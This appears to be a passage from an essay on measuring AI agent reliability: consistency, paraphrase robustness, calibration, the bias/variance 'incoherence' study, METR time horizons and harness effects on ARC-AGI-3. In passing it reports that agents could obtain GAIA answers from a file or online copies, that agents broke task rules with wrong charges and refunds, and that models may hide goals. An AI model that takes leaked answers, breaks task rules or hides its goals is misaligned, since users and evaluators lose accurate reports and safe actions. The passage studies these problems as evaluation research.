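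The agent that fails five times in six is more consistent than the one with 71.1 per cent accuracy, and it has a perfect score for faults. Because an agent this weak gets 0.69 for overall reliability, better agents have less room to improve. This makes progress in reliability look slower compared with progress in accuracy.

The figures for all 15 agents provide a test of whether fragile agents are less competent. Accuracy correlates at 0.92 with overall reliability, 0.43 with consistency of outcome and only 0.12 with robustness to paraphrase. The first correlation is high largely because reliability includes predictability, which ranges from 0.43 to 0.84, and an overconfident agent that usually fails is unlikely to score well on it. With only 15 agents, the true correlation for paraphrase could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6, but these results give no good reason to use an agent's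 sensitivity to paraphrase as a measure of its accuracy.

Faults in the test program also affected the accuracy figures. While preparing the final version, the researchers found that agents could get the correct answers to GAIA questions from a file in their working directory or from copies of the benchmark online. They also found that agents had failed every task involving an Excel spreadsheet because a piece of software was missing. Those failures were perfectly consistent, but they did not measure the model's underlying ability.

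The agents' confidence became more realistic over time, but many still could not tell which tasks they had failed. One way to measure this is to pair each success with each failure and count how often the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the agent with 80.0 per cent accuracy reached only 54 per cent. A person who reviewed its least confident answers would therefore catch few more mistakes than one who reviewed answers at random.

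Recent models also broke fewer of the rules for their tasks, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare but severe harm. They used GPT-4o to identify the violations and acknowledge that using a language model as the judge raises its own reliability concerns. Pan and colleagues would also count a correct answer as a failure if the model reached it by unsound reasoning. Checking the final answer or the final database cannot detect this.

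### Would enough capability make an agent reliable?

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that always succeeds, since it is perfectly consistent and can predict its own success perfectly. But they reply that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones. Below perfect accuracy, two agents can succeed equally often and still fail in very different ways. Users can learn to avoid the tasks an agent fails if it always fails the same ones, but not if it fails different tasks each time.

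Two agents on Princeton's website have accuracies of 50.3 and 52.8 per cent. The first varies more between identical runs, with a consistency of 0.55 against 0.73 for the second. But it loses less accuracy when users reword their requests, with a paraphrase ratio of 0.96 against 0.76. A single kind of fragility therefore isn't enough to rank even agents of similar accuracy.

The objection becomes stronger well before accuracy reaches 100 per cent. For an agent with overall accuracy a above one half, average consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², its value when the agent is equally likely to succeed at every task. This minimum is 0.36 at 80 per cent accuracy, 0.81 at 95 per cent and 0.96 at 99 per cent. A very accurate agent must therefore be fairly consistent on the tasks in the test. Robustness has no such minimum, because high accuracy with the original prompts doesn't guarantee any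 particular accuracy with new ones.

Consistency isn't always desirable either. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an idea-generating tool, which would be of little use if it produced the same list every time. They let users leave out measures that don't suit their purpose, so an agent's reliability score, like its competence, depends partly on what it is used for.

### Do models make the same mistake every time?

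Repeated runs can also show what kind of error a model makes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide error into squared bias and variance, which for a language model are the mistakes it repeats and those that differ between attempts. They define incoherence as

variance / error.

It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if all its error comes from variation between attempts.

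Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a model with less total error can be more incoherent. Suppose one model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a better one has a squared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 1.5. The better model's total error is 2 instead of 10, and its attempts vary less, but its incoherence is 0.75, compared with 0.2 for the worse model.

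The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, which were leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, programming problems and questions about safety. The researchers also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step.

The models' errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues found this in all the models and tasks they tested, and call it their most robust finding.

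The finding doesn't follow just from longer tasks being harder. Take a single task that a model either passes or fails, and let p be its probability of passing. If a failure counts as an error of 1, the average squared error is 1 − p, which divides into a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Incoherence, the variance's share of the error, is therefore p, so errors on a harder task, with a lower p, would be less incoherent here. Multiple-choice tests are more complicated because a model can also vary between several wrong answers.

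But it doesn't follow that long reasoning causes incoherence. Uncertainty may lead a model both to reason longer and to give different answers. Two of the paper's results point to this explanation. A model's errors became much more incoherent when it spontaneously reasoned longer than usual about a problem, but slightly less incoherent when the researchers deliberately allowed it more reasoning.

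The effect of model size was less clear. On easy tasks, larger models' errors were less incoherent. On hard tasks, size made no difference or made errors more incoherent. In the experiment with small models, the larger ones reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This inference goes beyond what they measured, because a model with highly incoherent errors can still have a small, constant bias that causes most of the harm. They acknowledge that wrong goals acquired in training remain a problem. They can also calculate bias only for tasks with a clearly defined right answer, which excludes many open-ended goals and any goal a model hides.

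The division of errors matters for measuring competence because perturbation and repetition mainly reveal variance. If variance makes up more of the error on long tasks than on short ones, running each task several times will detect a larger share of an agent's weaknesses on the long tasks. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that combining several attempts also reduces variance. However, combining attempts doesn't help once an agent has acted on an error, for example by sending a refund to the wrong customer.

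### One model, different scores

A model's score can also depend heavily on the success rate the tester requires. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed 50 per cent of the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way. In METR's 2025 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of about an hour and an 80 per cent horizon of about 15 minutes on the same tasks.

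METR finds these horizons by fitting a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, using the logarithm of each task's length. With horizons of 60 and 15 minutes, the probability of success on a task that takes a person t minutes is

60 / (60 + t).

The model would then succeed on a fifth of four-hour tasks. It would reach a 95 per cent success rate only on tasks that take a person about three minutes or less, and 99 per cent only on tasks that take about 36 seconds or less. The last two figures are extrapolations, and the curve may be inaccurate so far from its middle. Even so, they show why a model that can often do an hour's work may be unsuitable for a much shorter job that it must almost never get wrong.

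Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, and newer ones are too capable for the test to measure reliably. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The program that connects a model to a test, known as a harness, can make as much difference as the required success rate. ARC-AGI-3, which is unrelated to the science questions of ARC-Challenge, consists of interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used features designed by OpenAI for managing the model's context, the text available to it as it works.

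If those features only help the model keep track of what it has already seen, the higher score is good evidence that the model already had the ability and the standard harness hid it. That would meet the test proposed earlier for the defence that an obstacle hid an ability. The lower score is still fairer for comparing models from different companies, and the foundation uses it for that.

Neither score necessarily applies to a particular use. Pan and colleagues accept a claim of reliability only if it rests on results for the exact configuration in use, and they want the affected parts retested whenever the model, prompt or tools change. A company that runs GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's context features can't rely on the 99.9 per cent score, even though it uses the same model.
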